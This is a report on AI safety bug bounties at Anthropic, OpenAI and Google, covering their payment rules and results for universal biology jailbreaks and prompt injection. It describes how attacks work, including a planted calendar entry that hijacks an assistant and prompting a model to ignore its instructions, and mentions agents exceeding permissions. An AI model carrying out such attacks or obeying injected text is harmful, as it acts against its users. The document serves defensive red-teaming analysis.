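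Nobody in the program got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. Expert testers outside the program did find universal jailbreaks of it, using automated tools and, according to the paper, substantial effort. A bounty can therefore end without a complete success even when universal jailbreaks exist, and a determined attacker could also use automated tools to look for them.

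A jailbroken model may still give poor answers. Cunningham and colleagues used two of the testers' methods on Claude Opus 4 while it answered GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one method and to 49% with the other. A rubric that counts details might not detect this loss. The researchers were not very reassured, because the difference between the two methods suggests that attackers could develop others that reduce accuracy less.

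### How Anthropic changed the rewards

Before testing the two-stage system, Anthropic raised the maximum bounty to $35,000 and paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that worked on fewer questions. It also added a multiplier of 1.05 for each additional answer that was at least 75% as detailed as an unguarded model's.

These changes gave testers a reason to improve an answer that had already passed, which they had little reason to do in the 2024 round. The multiplier seems small for that purpose. Even if it compounds, eight strong answers would raise a payment by about 48%, and the $35,000 maximum may limit the increase. The larger payment for passing every question is probably the more important incentive.

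Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers the old questions and rubrics to practice with. It found that this improved the quality of the reports. Testers also had to record how they developed an attack and how long it took.

The free model alias dates from the same revision. Anthropic had previously given testers credits for its ordinary paid service, and it made the change partly to stop misuse of the platform. It counted queries only from users whose requests the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people who might be using the access for something else. Bug bounties don't usually have this problem, but access to a powerful model is valuable in itself, so some people may apply without much interest in attacking it.

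Cunningham and colleagues do not report how much Anthropic paid in any of these tests or how many people took part, so it is impossible to calculate an hourly rate like the $20 for the 2024 private round.

### OpenAI's three rounds

OpenAI announced its first bounty for universal jailbreaks on July 17, 2025, for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. It ran similar rounds for GPT-5 in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The terms come from OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). The start of testing for GPT-5.5 comes from VPN Central's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Test Universal Jailbreak Risks*.

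| | ChatGPT agent | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | July 17 to July 29, 2025 | August 25 to September 15, 2025 | April 23 to June 22, 2026 |
| Testing | From July 29, 2025 | From September 16, 2025 | April 28 to July 27, 2026 |
| Product in scope | ChatGPT agent only | GPT-5 only | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop only |
| Questions | Ten on biology and chemistry | Ten on biology and chemistry | Five on biology |
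| Conditions | One prompt, starting from a clean chat | One prompt, starting from a clean chat, without triggering moderation | One prompt, starting from a clean chat, without triggering moderation |
| Prize for passing every question with one prompt | $25,000 to the first | $25,000 to the first | $25,000 to the first, doubled to $50,000 in July |
| Prize for passing every question with several prompts | $10,000 to the first team | $10,000 to the first team | No fixed prize |
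| Partial success | Smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion | Smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion | Smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion |

OpenAI invited people from a vetted list of biology red-teamers, who specialize in attacking systems to find weaknesses, and also considered applications. In 2025 it wanted people with experience in AI red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk. Applicants submitted their name, affiliation, track record and a 150-word plan. They needed a ChatGPT account and had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. In the GPT-5.5 round, OpenAI admitted people in groups and could accept someone for a later group without a new application.

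The clean-chat rule requires a tester to begin a new conversation, so earlier messages cannot have prepared the model to cooperate. This rule and the single-prompt requirement make a claim easy to check, because OpenAI's staff can use the same prompt in new conversations. From the GPT-5 round onward, a tester who got every answer but triggered OpenAI's moderation would not qualify for the main prize.

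These conditions are stricter than what an attacker needs, because someone who got all ten answers with ten different prompts would have the same information. OpenAI recognized this in 2025 with the $10,000 prize but dropped it from the GPT-5.5 round. The argument for the stricter test is that a single reusable prompt can spread easily and works for people with no skill, while separate prompts take more effort to find and may need new work for every new question.

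The change from ten questions to five may have made the challenge easier. If a prompt had an independent 80% chance of passing each question, it would pass all ten about 11% of the time and all five about 33% of the time. But in practice the results for different questions are related, and OpenAI may have kept the hardest ones, so the number of questions alone is a poor measure of difficulty.

OpenAI also restricted the GPT-5.5 round to Codex Desktop, the desktop version of its coding agent. A universal jailbreak that worked only in the ChatGPT app would not have qualified, even though the app used the same model.

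### The link to OpenAI's "High" threshold

OpenAI's equivalent of the Responsible Scaling Policy is its Preparedness Framework. A model is at the "High" level in biology if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. A model at the higher "Critical" level could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it releases a model at the High level.

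In its system card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI said it was treating the product as High capability in biology and chemistry. As protection, it trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, installed two automated systems that check all the product's traffic, and set up a process for banning users who try to create a biological threat. OpenAI thought a real attacker would need to question the model repeatedly over weeks or months, which helps explain why it wanted universal jailbreaks more than prompts that produced one bad answer.

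OpenAI handled reports from the bounty under what it called its rapid remediation protocol. The staff responsible for the protocol also looked for jailbreaks on social media and in ordinary users' conversations. When they received a report, they might reproduce the jailbreak, confirm that the automated systems had missed it, and then patch those systems, change the policy or ask for the model to be retrained.

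This was a considerable change from OpenAI's 2023 position that it could not fix such problems directly. OpenAI could now patch a classifier quickly, even though the underlying model might still be vulnerable. The change applied only to a narrow set of biological and chemical questions, and OpenAI still did not pay for jailbreaks in general.

OpenAI wrote in its system card for GPT-5.6 that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and that it aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find. A bounty is a reasonable way to measure that effort if the company records how long people work. Anthropic has published such figures, but the GPT-5.6 card includes none from OpenAI's bounty.

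The bounties' connection to the thresholds also depends on their timing. Anthropic's May 2025 round tested a safeguard before the company relied on it for a release. OpenAI opened its bounties for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 after releasing the products, so those bounties could reveal mistakes in the safeguards but could not inform the decision to release. OpenAI had other testers to inform that decision.

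### OpenAI's standing program and its current scope

On July 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that the GPT-5.5 round would become an ongoing private program, the OpenAI Bio Bounty Program. The company doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 for the new GPT-5.6 and for the 18 days remaining in the GPT-5.5 round. Partial successes could still earn smaller awards.

Admission became slightly simpler. OpenAI accepts applications on a rolling basis, and applicants give their name, affiliation and experience. People who had applied for the GPT-5.5 round did not have to reapply. Participants still need an existing ChatGPT account and must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

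OpenAI gave no reason for doubling the reward. It might have wanted to attract stronger testers after nobody won, or it might have decided that a success on a more capable model was worth more.

After July 27, only GPT-5.6 remained in scope. OpenAI said that the program would cover its frontier models "starting with GPT‑5.6 and going forward", and that it would tell its researchers about later changes. Newer models will probably join the program, but OpenAI did not commit to announcing them publicly. GPT-5.6 is a family of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI treats all three as High in biology, but did not specify in the announcement whether a tester can choose any of them.

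The question of scope became more important in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test with prompts that other AI models wrote to break OpenAI's earlier models. Astra refused 97.3% of the high-risk biology prompts, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%. OpenAI ran the test without the additional safeguards it uses in public products, and chose prompts likely to defeat the older models. Even so, an attack on GPT-5.6 may reveal little about Astra. A bounty limited to GPT-5.6 would test a substantially different model from the most capable one OpenAI offers.

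Anthropic avoids this uncertainty by pointing its free alias to the newest model, but a tester's unfinished work may stop being useful when the model changes. OpenAI names a model and an end date, which gave testers in the GPT-5.5 round a stable target for three months.

### What OpenAI has not published

OpenAI published its card for ChatGPT agent before testing began, so the card could not include results. The GPT-5.5 card also describes a bounty that was just opening. It says OpenAI wants to learn whether a reproducible universal jailbreak exists, but its section on the program reports nothing from the two rounds in 2025.

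Later cards describe other tests at length. The GPT-5.6 card covers automated searches for jailbreaks, more than a month of work by four private companies, and testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Its sections on biology and safeguards give no bounty results. The GPT-6 Astra card appeared more than five weeks after the GPT-5.5 round ended, so it could have included the outcome. Its section on safeguards reports work by four private companies and a test by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, but does not mention the bounty.

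OpenAI has published some figures about its biology safeguards. It reported that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic published the number of participants in its 2024 bounty round, their hours and the number of questions they passed, and OpenAI could do the same for its bounty without explaining any attack.

None of these cards or announcements shows whether anyone won a prize or what OpenAI paid in smaller awards, so we can't assume that no one succeeded. Even a statement that nobody had won would be weak evidence about the safeguards without the number of testers and the time they spent.

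### How the two designs differ

The table compares Anthropic's standing program, as of May 2026, with OpenAI's program after the July 2026 announcement. Where OpenAI's announcement gives no detail, the table lists the rules of the GPT-5.5 round, marked as such.

| Feature | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | A biology set that Anthropic shares with participants; eight CBRN questions in its published tests | A fixed biology challenge; five questions in the GPT-5.5 round |
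| What counts as success | Detailed, accurate answers across a wide range of questions | One prompt that passes every question from a clean chat without triggering moderation (GPT-5.5 round) |
| Payment | Up to $35,000 on a sliding scale | $50,000, with discretionary awards for partial success |
| Who can earn the main reward | Anyone with a novel universal jailbreak | The first person to succeed (GPT-5.5 round) |
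| Model access | Free alias for the latest model with its live classifiers | A bounty platform, for which participants need a ChatGPT account |
| Applications | Rolling | Rolling |

A team could expect to earn more from Anthropic's program even though OpenAI's prize is larger. Suppose that 20 teams take part, that each has the same independent chance p of finding a universal jailbreak, and that any successful team is equally likely to be first. If only the first success earns $50,000, each team's expected prize is $50,000 × (1 − (1 − p)^20) / 20. If every success earns Anthropic's maximum of $35,000, each team's expected prize is $35,000 × p.

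The two amounts are equal when p is about 4%. At 1%, OpenAI's rule is worth about $455 to each team and Anthropic's $350. At 10%, OpenAI's is worth about $2,200 and Anthropic's $3,500, because several teams are likely to succeed and only one of them can win OpenAI's prize. With OpenAI's earlier prize of $25,000, Anthropic's rule would have been worth more at any value of p.

This example favors Anthropic, because not every universal jailbreak earns the maximum and two teams might find the same one. It also leaves out partial awards, and OpenAI may no longer limit the prize to the first success. Still, it suggests that a single large prize makes the most sense for a safeguard that very few people can break.

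The payment rules also affect what each company learns. Of the 21 high-risk vulnerabilities in Anthropic's published tests, only five are listed as passing all eight questions. Under an all-or-nothing rule, the people who found the other 16 would not have been guaranteed payment. Some might have continued until they passed every question, but others might have given up without reporting anything. OpenAI's discretionary awards reduce this problem only if testers trust the company to pay them.

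A prize for the first success is easier to administer, because OpenAI only has to decide which complete submission arrived first. Anthropic has to judge whether each jailbreak is novel, which again raises the difficulty of recognizing duplicates. It accepts that extra work to give researchers a reason to keep reporting jailbreaks after someone else has succeeded.

Participants in both programs get less access than a developer can give a few trusted partners. When the UK AI Security Institute looked for universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's biology safeguards, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, models with some protections removed, and internal policies on biological misuse. The institute could also read the reasoning of the systems that monitored the model, and OpenAI switched off some safeguards so the institute could test others separately. Such access makes it easier to find the weak part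 of a system and explain why it failed, but bounty results give a more realistic idea of how hard an attack is because participants' access is closer to an ordinary attacker's.

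## From October 2025: public AI bounties at Google and OpenAI that exclude jailbreaks

Google opened a bounty dedicated to AI flaws on October 6, 2025, and OpenAI opened one on March 25, 2026. Both are public, unlike the biology bounties, and both pay mainly for attacks that harm someone other than the attacker. Neither pays for jailbreaks. At launch, Google offered up to $30,000 for a single report and OpenAI up to $7,500.

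### What Google pays for

Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program took over the AI rules that had been part of the company's abuse program since 2023. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) presents the change mainly as a simplification, with a single set of rules and reward tables for security flaws and abuse. The program covers flaws to which interaction with a generative AI system is integral, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. An ordinary login bug in the Gemini app would presumably still go to one of Google's other programs.

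The table lists the qualifying attacks. Their descriptions come from SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* and *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post that compares the bounties at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

| Attack | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Rogue actions | Making an AI product change a victim's account or data, with a clear effect on security |
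| Sensitive data exfiltration | Leaking a victim's sensitive information, such as emails, without the victim's approval |
| Phishing enablement | Planting convincing fake content that other users will see on a Google site, without a label marking it as user-generated |
| Model theft | Extracting the complete, confidential parameters of a model |
| Context manipulation | Lasting interference, from another account, with what a victim's AI product remembers or reads |
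| Access control bypass | Extracting data that the attacker should not have but that is not sensitive |
| Unauthorized use | Switching on features on Google's servers without permission |
| Denial of service | Persistently stopping an AI service from working for other users |

Google can also reward other security or abuse issues at its discretion. It gives the highest priority to rogue actions and sensitive data exfiltration.

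Prompt injections are out of scope if they only change what a model writes. SecurityWeek's report that they are excluded along with jailbreaks therefore does not contradict the first two rows. heise's *AI bug bounty programme pays up to 30,000 US dollars per bug* confirms that Google pays for an injection that the victim cannot see and that changes the victim's account. Eligibility therefore depends more on an attack's result than on its technique, as it did under Google's 2023 criteria.

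Google also divides its AI products into three tiers. The flagship tier contains the AI features of Google Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications, such as Gmail and Drive. The standard tier includes AI Studio, a tool for developers, and Jules, a coding agent. Most other products with AI features belong to the third tier.

The base reward for a rogue action is up to $20,000 in a flagship product and $15,000 in a standard one. For sensitive data exfiltration, Google offers up to $15,000 in both of those tiers and $10,000 in the third. The maximum under the abuse program's earlier pay scale was $13,337.

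### How Google calculates a reward

In one of heise's examples, an attacker sends someone a manipulated Google Calendar entry, and the victim's AI assistant reads it and opens the smart shutters in the victim's home. The flaw counts as AI-related because it depends on a language model following planted text, and it is a rogue action because the assistant acted against its user. If the assistant is the Gemini app, which is in the flagship tier, the base reward is up to $20,000.

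Google then adjusts the base for the quality of the report. In early 2025, the general rules for Google's bounties used three multipliers:

- A low-quality report earned half the base, or $10,000 in this example.
- A good report earned the full $20,000. It described the flaw accurately, gave steps for reproducing it reliably and demonstrated the impact.
- An exceptional report earned 1.5 times the base, or $30,000. It also proposed a patch or other effective protection and analyzed the root cause, which helps Google find similar flaws.

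The highest multiplier produces the $30,000 maximum Google announced for the AI program. With a multiplier of 1.5, the same attack on a standard product would earn up to $22,500. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the AI program uses the same multipliers as Google's other bounties. According to heise, the bonus depends on novelty as well as quality, so Google may have changed how it divides the bonus since early 2025.

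The shutter attack might earn less in practice. Under its general rules, Google can reduce a reward if the impact is minor, if the attacker already needs some access to the victim's data, or if the victim has to do a lot for the attack to work. Opening shutters is a nuisance for most people, so Google might rate it well below an attack that deletes their email. A reward panel makes the final decision.

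The right category can also be unclear. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* gives a malicious calendar invitation as an example of context manipulation rather than a rogue action. The tester does not have to decide which category applies, because Google promised that a single panel would look at both the abuse and security tables and pay the highest amount available.

Under the general rules, Google pays only the first person who reports a flaw. It cannot pay people on sanctions lists or in sanctioned territories, such as Iran and North Korea, and it has stopped paying people in Russia. Anyone else can submit a report without an invitation. Testers may attack only their own accounts.

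### Why Google excludes jailbreaks

Google gave two reasons for excluding jailbreaks, alignment issues (a model behaving in ways its developer did not intend) and other problems with what a model writes. The first was that it did not believe "a Vulnerability Reward Program is the right format" for them, because Google runs its bounties to get security and abuse reports directly from researchers and reward them quickly.

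Google's second reason was that its safety teams need details such as the model version and the user's context to diagnose the behavior and then retrain the whole model. Kotsovinos and Flynn asked people to use the feedback function inside each product, which records those details. Google does not pay for this feedback.

The second reason is a good argument for using the feedback function, but it doesn't do much to justify refusing to pay. In its 2024 private round, Anthropic asked testers for the ID number of each message and retrieved the exchanges from its own records. Google could ask for something similar, or let researchers submit feedback in the product and then claim a reward for it.

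Retraining is a more serious difficulty, because if a fix has to wait for a later version of the model, Google cannot close the report quickly, and other people may report the same weakness in the meantime. But a company can pay before it has a fix, as Brundage and colleagues pointed out in 2020. GitLab pays part of its larger bounties at triage.

The best argument against Google's position is that Anthropic and OpenAI were already paying for jailbreaks when Google announced its program. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) was offering $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer all ten of the program's questions. Both companies had made the problem manageable by limiting it to techniques that work across a fixed set of dangerous questions.

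*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* argues that Google should pay for jailbreaks at least when they produce dangerous information. This would still exclude rude jokes and most other embarrassing replies. It would also fix an oddity in the present rules, under which a tester can earn $10,000 for a data leak in a minor Google product but nothing for getting a model to give detailed help with a biological weapon.

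Google could answer that its rivals' biology bounties differ from a public one because they admit selected people, require non-disclosure agreements and need experts who can judge answers about biology. A public bounty has none of these controls and would invite anyone to try to extract weapons information from a Google product. This is a reasonable case for keeping jailbreaks out of the public program, but it does not explain why Google could not run a separate private one, as OpenAI does alongside its public bounty.

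Alignment issues are harder to narrow in the same way. A tester who reports that a model deceived its user has to show that the model did not simply make an error, and there is no agreed set of tests for a company to use as a fixed target. Google's argument about the format seems stronger for alignment issues than for biological jailbreaks.

### What Google has paid

By the launch in October 2025, Google had paid over $430,000 for AI-related flaws, according to Kotsovinos and Flynn. Much of the growth in payouts came from live events. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports that the company held its first AI hacking event, which was invitation-only, in Tokyo in April 2025. Participants filed more than 70 reports and earned more than $400,000, or roughly $5,700 a report. Through December 2024, Google's standing bounty had paid an average of about $360 a report.

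The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the $360 average includes many reports that earned nothing. Still, Google had invited the participants and gathered them for a short, intensive session, so it could expect better findings than from an open form. In early 2025, by contrast, Anthropic's open challenge produced a universal jailbreak after its private round had not.

The year-end figures are harder to reconcile:

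| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Over $430,000 | AI-related rewards up to October 2025 | Kotsovinos and Flynn |
| Over $400,000 | The Tokyo event in April 2025 | Google |
| $350,000 or $390,000 | The new AI program | TechRadar gives the lower figure and heise the higher |
| $890,000 | All AI-related rewards in 2025 | heise; TechRadar gives the same total without limiting it to the year |

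TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* puts the new program's payouts at $350,000, and heise's article on the annual results puts them at $390,000. SecurityWeek attributes the full $890,000 to the program, probably because it did not separate out payouts for AI reports that Google had handled under its abuse rules earlier in the year.

If the new program paid $350,000, the other AI rewards in 2025 came to $540,000. The Tokyo event accounts for about $400,000 of that, leaving roughly $140,000 for everything else, or about $100,000 using heise's figure. Either amount is plausible for nine months of ordinary reports.

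The $430,000 does not fit this breakdown, because it was supposed to include all AI rewards since 2023 and $540,000 in 2025 alone would exceed it. Google may have used an older count, left out some event rewards, or decided some rewards for earlier reports after the launch. TechRadar's wording could also mean that the $890,000 is a total for all years, which would narrow the gap but not close it. Either way, the $430,000 and the $890,000 overlap, so adding them would count some rewards twice.

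According to heise, the $890,000 in AI rewards covers 2025. If that is right, one event in Tokyo produced about 45% of Google's AI rewards that year, and AI made up about 5% of the $17.1 million Google paid across all its bounties.

Google may also have paid for AI flaws at an event in Mexico City in October, where participants filed 107 reports and earned $566,000. The event also covered Android and cloud services, and Google did not give a separate total for AI in its review.

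### Google's rules in 2026

Google's AI program appears to have changed little in its first year. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, which dates from the time of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty, describes essentially the same categories, a maximum base reward of $20,000 and the same exclusion of jailbreaks. It adds that hallucinations are not eligible. Google was still directing AI-related reports to the program in October 2026.

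Google changed its bounties for conventional software much more. In 2026 it raised some rewards for Android and cut many for its Chrome browser, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. It also began to prefer short reports with only a way to reproduce the bug and the files needed to confirm it. Under its general rules in early 2025, Google had offered 50% more for a report with a root cause analysis and a proposed patch. Language models can now write a convincing analysis of a bug that does not exist, so a long report is much weaker evidence of careful work than it used to be.

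### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

On March 25, OpenAI (2026) announced its public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that can cause real harm but do not meet its definition of a security vulnerability. Bugcrowd hosts both this program and OpenAI's older security bounty. The scope of the new program has three parts.

The first part covers agents, which are AI products that take actions for a user. OpenAI pays for reports of third-party prompt injection that makes a victim's agent do something harmful or reveal sensitive information. It also accepts reports of an agent performing forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale, and of other potentially harmful actions if the harm is plausible and material. The products in scope include the Atlas browser, the coding agent Codex and the connectors that link ChatGPT to outside services, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program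 for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

In the second part, testers can report flaws that expose OpenAI's proprietary information, including model replies that reveal such information about the model's reasoning. A tester might obtain such a reply by prompting the model to disregard its instructions, which is close to a jailbreak. The leak would harm OpenAI itself, as model theft would harm Google.

In the third part, which covers accounts, OpenAI pays for reports of ways to bypass its controls on automated use, make an account look more trustworthy than it is, or evade a suspension or ban. These controls also matter for the biology safeguards, because banning users who try to create a biological threat achieves little if they can easily return.

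OpenAI's highest reward is $7,500, for reporting a severe, consistently reproducible problem and recommending clear steps to reduce the risk. OpenAI decides whether to pay and how much. It can also reward a flaw outside the three listed areas if it leads directly to user harm and has a discrete fix.

OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from the program and refers to its private biology bounties as the exception. The program's exclusion applies however dangerous the jailbreak is, although OpenAI's examples are mild, such as getting the model to be rude or to repeat information that is easy to find with a search engine. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* quotes the program's rules as calling disallowed content "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes".

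OpenAI gave nearly the same reason in 2023, though it has since set up a process for patching its biology classifiers when someone reports a jailbreak. That process is consistent with the reason if OpenAI can make quick repairs only where it has a dedicated classifier. For most other subjects it relies more on training, and a public bounty would bring in reports about those subjects too.

### The 50% rule

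A prompt injection qualifies for OpenAI's safety bounty only if the tester can reproduce it at least half the time. This requirement addresses the problem of unreliable reports that Brown and Jaycox described at Google.

The rule saves a lot of checking. If an attack works half the time and the attempts are independent, five attempts give a 97% chance of seeing it succeed at least once (1 − 0.5^5). If it works once in a hundred tries, a 95% chance takes 299 attempts. A company that receives many false reports cannot test each one that many times by hand, although it could automate the attempts.

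*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* argues that the threshold is far too high because a rare failure can still do great damage. The argument is persuasive for prompt injection, where an attacker can send the same text to many people at almost no cost. An attack that works 5% of the time and reaches 10,000 users' agents would hijack about 500 of them. OpenAI would not have to pay a bounty for it under a strict reading of the rule.

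The post's other example is a terrorist group that needs only one successful jailbreak to get help with a weapon. A lower threshold would not bring that case into scope, because OpenAI's announcement applies the threshold to prompt injection and the program excludes jailbreaks.

OpenAI's rules on Bugcrowd are also somewhat more flexible than the announcement. As quoted in the post, they allow high-impact "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the researcher shows that the result was not a fluke. A tester with a severe attack that works 20% of the time has some reason to report it, but cannot be confident of payment.

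The announcement does not specify how many attempts a tester should make. With only ten attempts, chance would affect many decisions near the threshold. An attack with a true success rate of 40% would succeed at least five times in ten about 37% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% would succeed fewer than five times about 17% of the time. A company could reduce both errors by requiring more attempts, or avoid a sharp limit by gradually lowering the reward for less reliable attacks.

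### How reports move between OpenAI's two bounties

A researcher may not know whether a flaw counts as a safety problem or a security vulnerability. OpenAI's safety and security teams both triage reports to the new program and can transfer a report to the other bounty, depending on its scope and which team owns the affected system.

Someone who finds a way to keep using ChatGPT after a ban should report it to OpenAI's safety bounty, while someone who reaches features or data beyond their account's permissions should use the security bounty. A single attack can involve both kinds of problem. A hijacked agent might act against its user, which is a safety problem, and then exploit a faulty permission check to read another customer's files, which is a security vulnerability.

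A report's classification can greatly affect the payment. When the safety bounty opened with a maximum of $7,500, the security bounty already offered up to $100,000. OpenAI had raised that maximum from $20,000 in March 2025, as SecurityWeek reported in *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*. OpenAI's announcement does not explain whether a transferred report earns a reward under the receiving program's rules.

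Google's single panel is simpler for the researcher, because the panel has to consider both reward tables and choose the higher amount. OpenAI's arrangement lets the safety team set its own standards for harm, but also gives researchers a reason to describe a safety problem as a security one.

### What OpenAI's safety bounty has paid

The program's early payments were small. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* cites the program's page in 2026, when OpenAI had rewarded six vulnerabilities in total. The average payout over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The much older security bounty had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities by March 2026.

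The post says the safety program started in July 2025, eight months before OpenAI announced it publicly. OpenAI may have created the page earlier and first used it privately. If so, most researchers had only a few months to find anything, which makes the small total less surprising.

The post gives three possible explanations for the low payments: OpenAI's products may already be robust, too few people may know about the program, or OpenAI may be interpreting the rules narrowly to save money. The author considers the first the most likely, but six rewards are too few to tell. It would help to know how many reports were rejected and why, but OpenAI had not made this public. The author suggests that companies publish examples of accepted and rejected findings, with the amounts paid, so that researchers waste less time on reports that will not qualify.

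The low maximum may be another reason. Finding a reliable way to hijack a well-defended agent can take weeks, and a researcher with that skill can earn more at Google, which pays a base reward of up to $20,000 for a similar attack on a flagship product.

### Where the two scopes differ

| | Google's AI program | OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection that harms a user | In scope | In scope if it works at least half the time |
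| Other harmful actions by an agent | At Google's discretion, unless an attack fits a listed category | In scope if the harm is plausible and material |
| Company secrets | Complete, confidential model parameters | Proprietary information, including information about a model's reasoning |
| Evading bans and limits on automation | Not a listed category | In scope |
| Use of features without permission | In scope | Belongs in the security bounty |
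| Phishing and denial of service | In scope | Not listed categories |
| Jailbreaks | Excluded; feedback inside the product | Excluded; private biology bounty |
| Highest reward at launch | $20,000, or $30,000 with multipliers | $7,500 |

The two programs agree most closely on prompt injection. Both companies sell agents that read email and web pages written by strangers. An attack on such an agent has a victim, visible damage and often a practical defense, such as asking the user to confirm an action. Prompt injection is therefore a natural subject for a bounty, and the agreement is only weak evidence that OpenAI copied Google.

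OpenAI's program covers more cases than Google's in which an agent causes harm without an attacker. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* summarizes OpenAI's rules as including agents that exceed their permissions or act without the user's proper understanding or confirmation. Some of these failures would count as alignment issues, which Google excludes. OpenAI asks only whether the model did something harmful, so nobody has to prove what it intended.

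Google's program is broader in other respects, partly because it covers both security and abuse. A fair comparison of what the companies pay for must include OpenAI's security bounty, which covers many of the flaws that its safety program does not.

### AI-written reports and Google's pause

During 2026, several public bounties received more AI-written reports than their staff could handle. Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped taking submissions to its bounty in January. The Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for reports of flaws in shared open-source software, later paused new submissions. InfoWorld reported that, as a result, the project behind Node.js, a platform for running JavaScript, could no longer pay rewards.

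Google first tried to raise its standards. In March, staff at its open-source bounty complained that many AI-written reports contained made-up ways to trigger a flaw or described bugs with little effect on security. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) describes the response as a ban on AI-generated submissions, but in the statement it quotes, Google said only that it would require better proof.

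Despite the stricter standard, Google suspended most of the open-source program on October 1, 2026, until 2027, citing "a significant rise in automated submissions" that were mostly invalid. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) says the pause does not affect reports already submitted or reports about the supply chain, meaning the tools and outside components that go into the software. Google plans to redesign the program and give an update in the first quarter of 2027.

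The pause applied to Google's open-source program, not its AI bounty. The open-source program covers code that Google publishes for anyone to use and pays rewards from $100 to $31,337. Google sends flaws closely linked to its AI products to the AI program instead. During the pause, Google encouraged researchers to look for flaws covered by its other bounties, so some of the automated reports may move to those programs.

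AI tools have also made it easier to find real bugs. SecurityWeek connects the changes to Chrome's rewards with the arrival of models such as Claude Mythos, and reports that Google expected to pay more in total in 2026 even though individual rewards might fall. If useful findings become more common, a company can pay less for each one and still get more of them, and the work of checking them becomes the main limit.

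If people have to read each report, this strengthens the case against opening a jailbreak bounty to everyone. It matters less if the company can check claims automatically, as Anthropic did in its public challenge. An automated grader can check jailbreaks against a fixed set of questions, but a person still has to assess a report of a new kind of harm. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* recommends using language models to screen submissions so that companies can admit more people, but an automated grader can reward long, useless answers, as Anthropic found in 2024.

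### OpenAI's higher security rewards

OpenAI responded to the new conditions by raising the rewards in its security bounty in early November 2026. The midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT or Codex can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000.

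The most widely reported figure, $172,000, is the maximum reward for an exceptional critical flaw, including bonuses. The base reward for such a flaw is still $100,000, as in 2025, so bonuses account for the entire increase. One bonus multiplies the base reward for a high-quality report, and another depends on a researcher's level in a new five-tier loyalty program. OpenAI will also set aside money for short campaigns on newly launched features.

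The quality bonus favors reports with a reliable proof of concept that isolates the bug, shows when an attacker can exploit it and makes the impact clear. Google similarly asked Chrome researchers for a way to reproduce a bug and little else. Loyalty bonuses may also help, because they pay more to people whose earlier reports were good and nothing extra to someone submitting hundreds of automated guesses from a new account.

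OpenAI applied the new ranges to reports still awaiting a reward. For rewards from the previous 30 days, it promised to pay the difference if the new rules would have given more.

OpenAI's engineers also use its models to find vulnerabilities and test fixes. With the new rewards, OpenAI announced a security exercise in which researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral, would use OpenAI's models to attack the company's defenses. If the models find most of the easy flaws, outsiders will have to look for harder ones, which may be why OpenAI was willing to pay so much more per report.

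The increase applied to the security bounty. If the safety bounty's maximum is still $7,500, OpenAI now offers up to about 23 times as much for an exceptional security flaw as for the most serious safety problem in its public program. In July 2026, it raised its private prize for a universal biology jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000, which is between the two maximums.

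## June to December 2026: a disputed jailbreak and a shared severity scale

On June 12, 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic had released the model three days earlier, reporting that a bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic then opened an unpaid channel for reports of cyber jailbreaks and, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, began drafting a scale for rating their severity.

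### The bounty before the release

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its program for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for general use, so its safety depended much more on classifiers.

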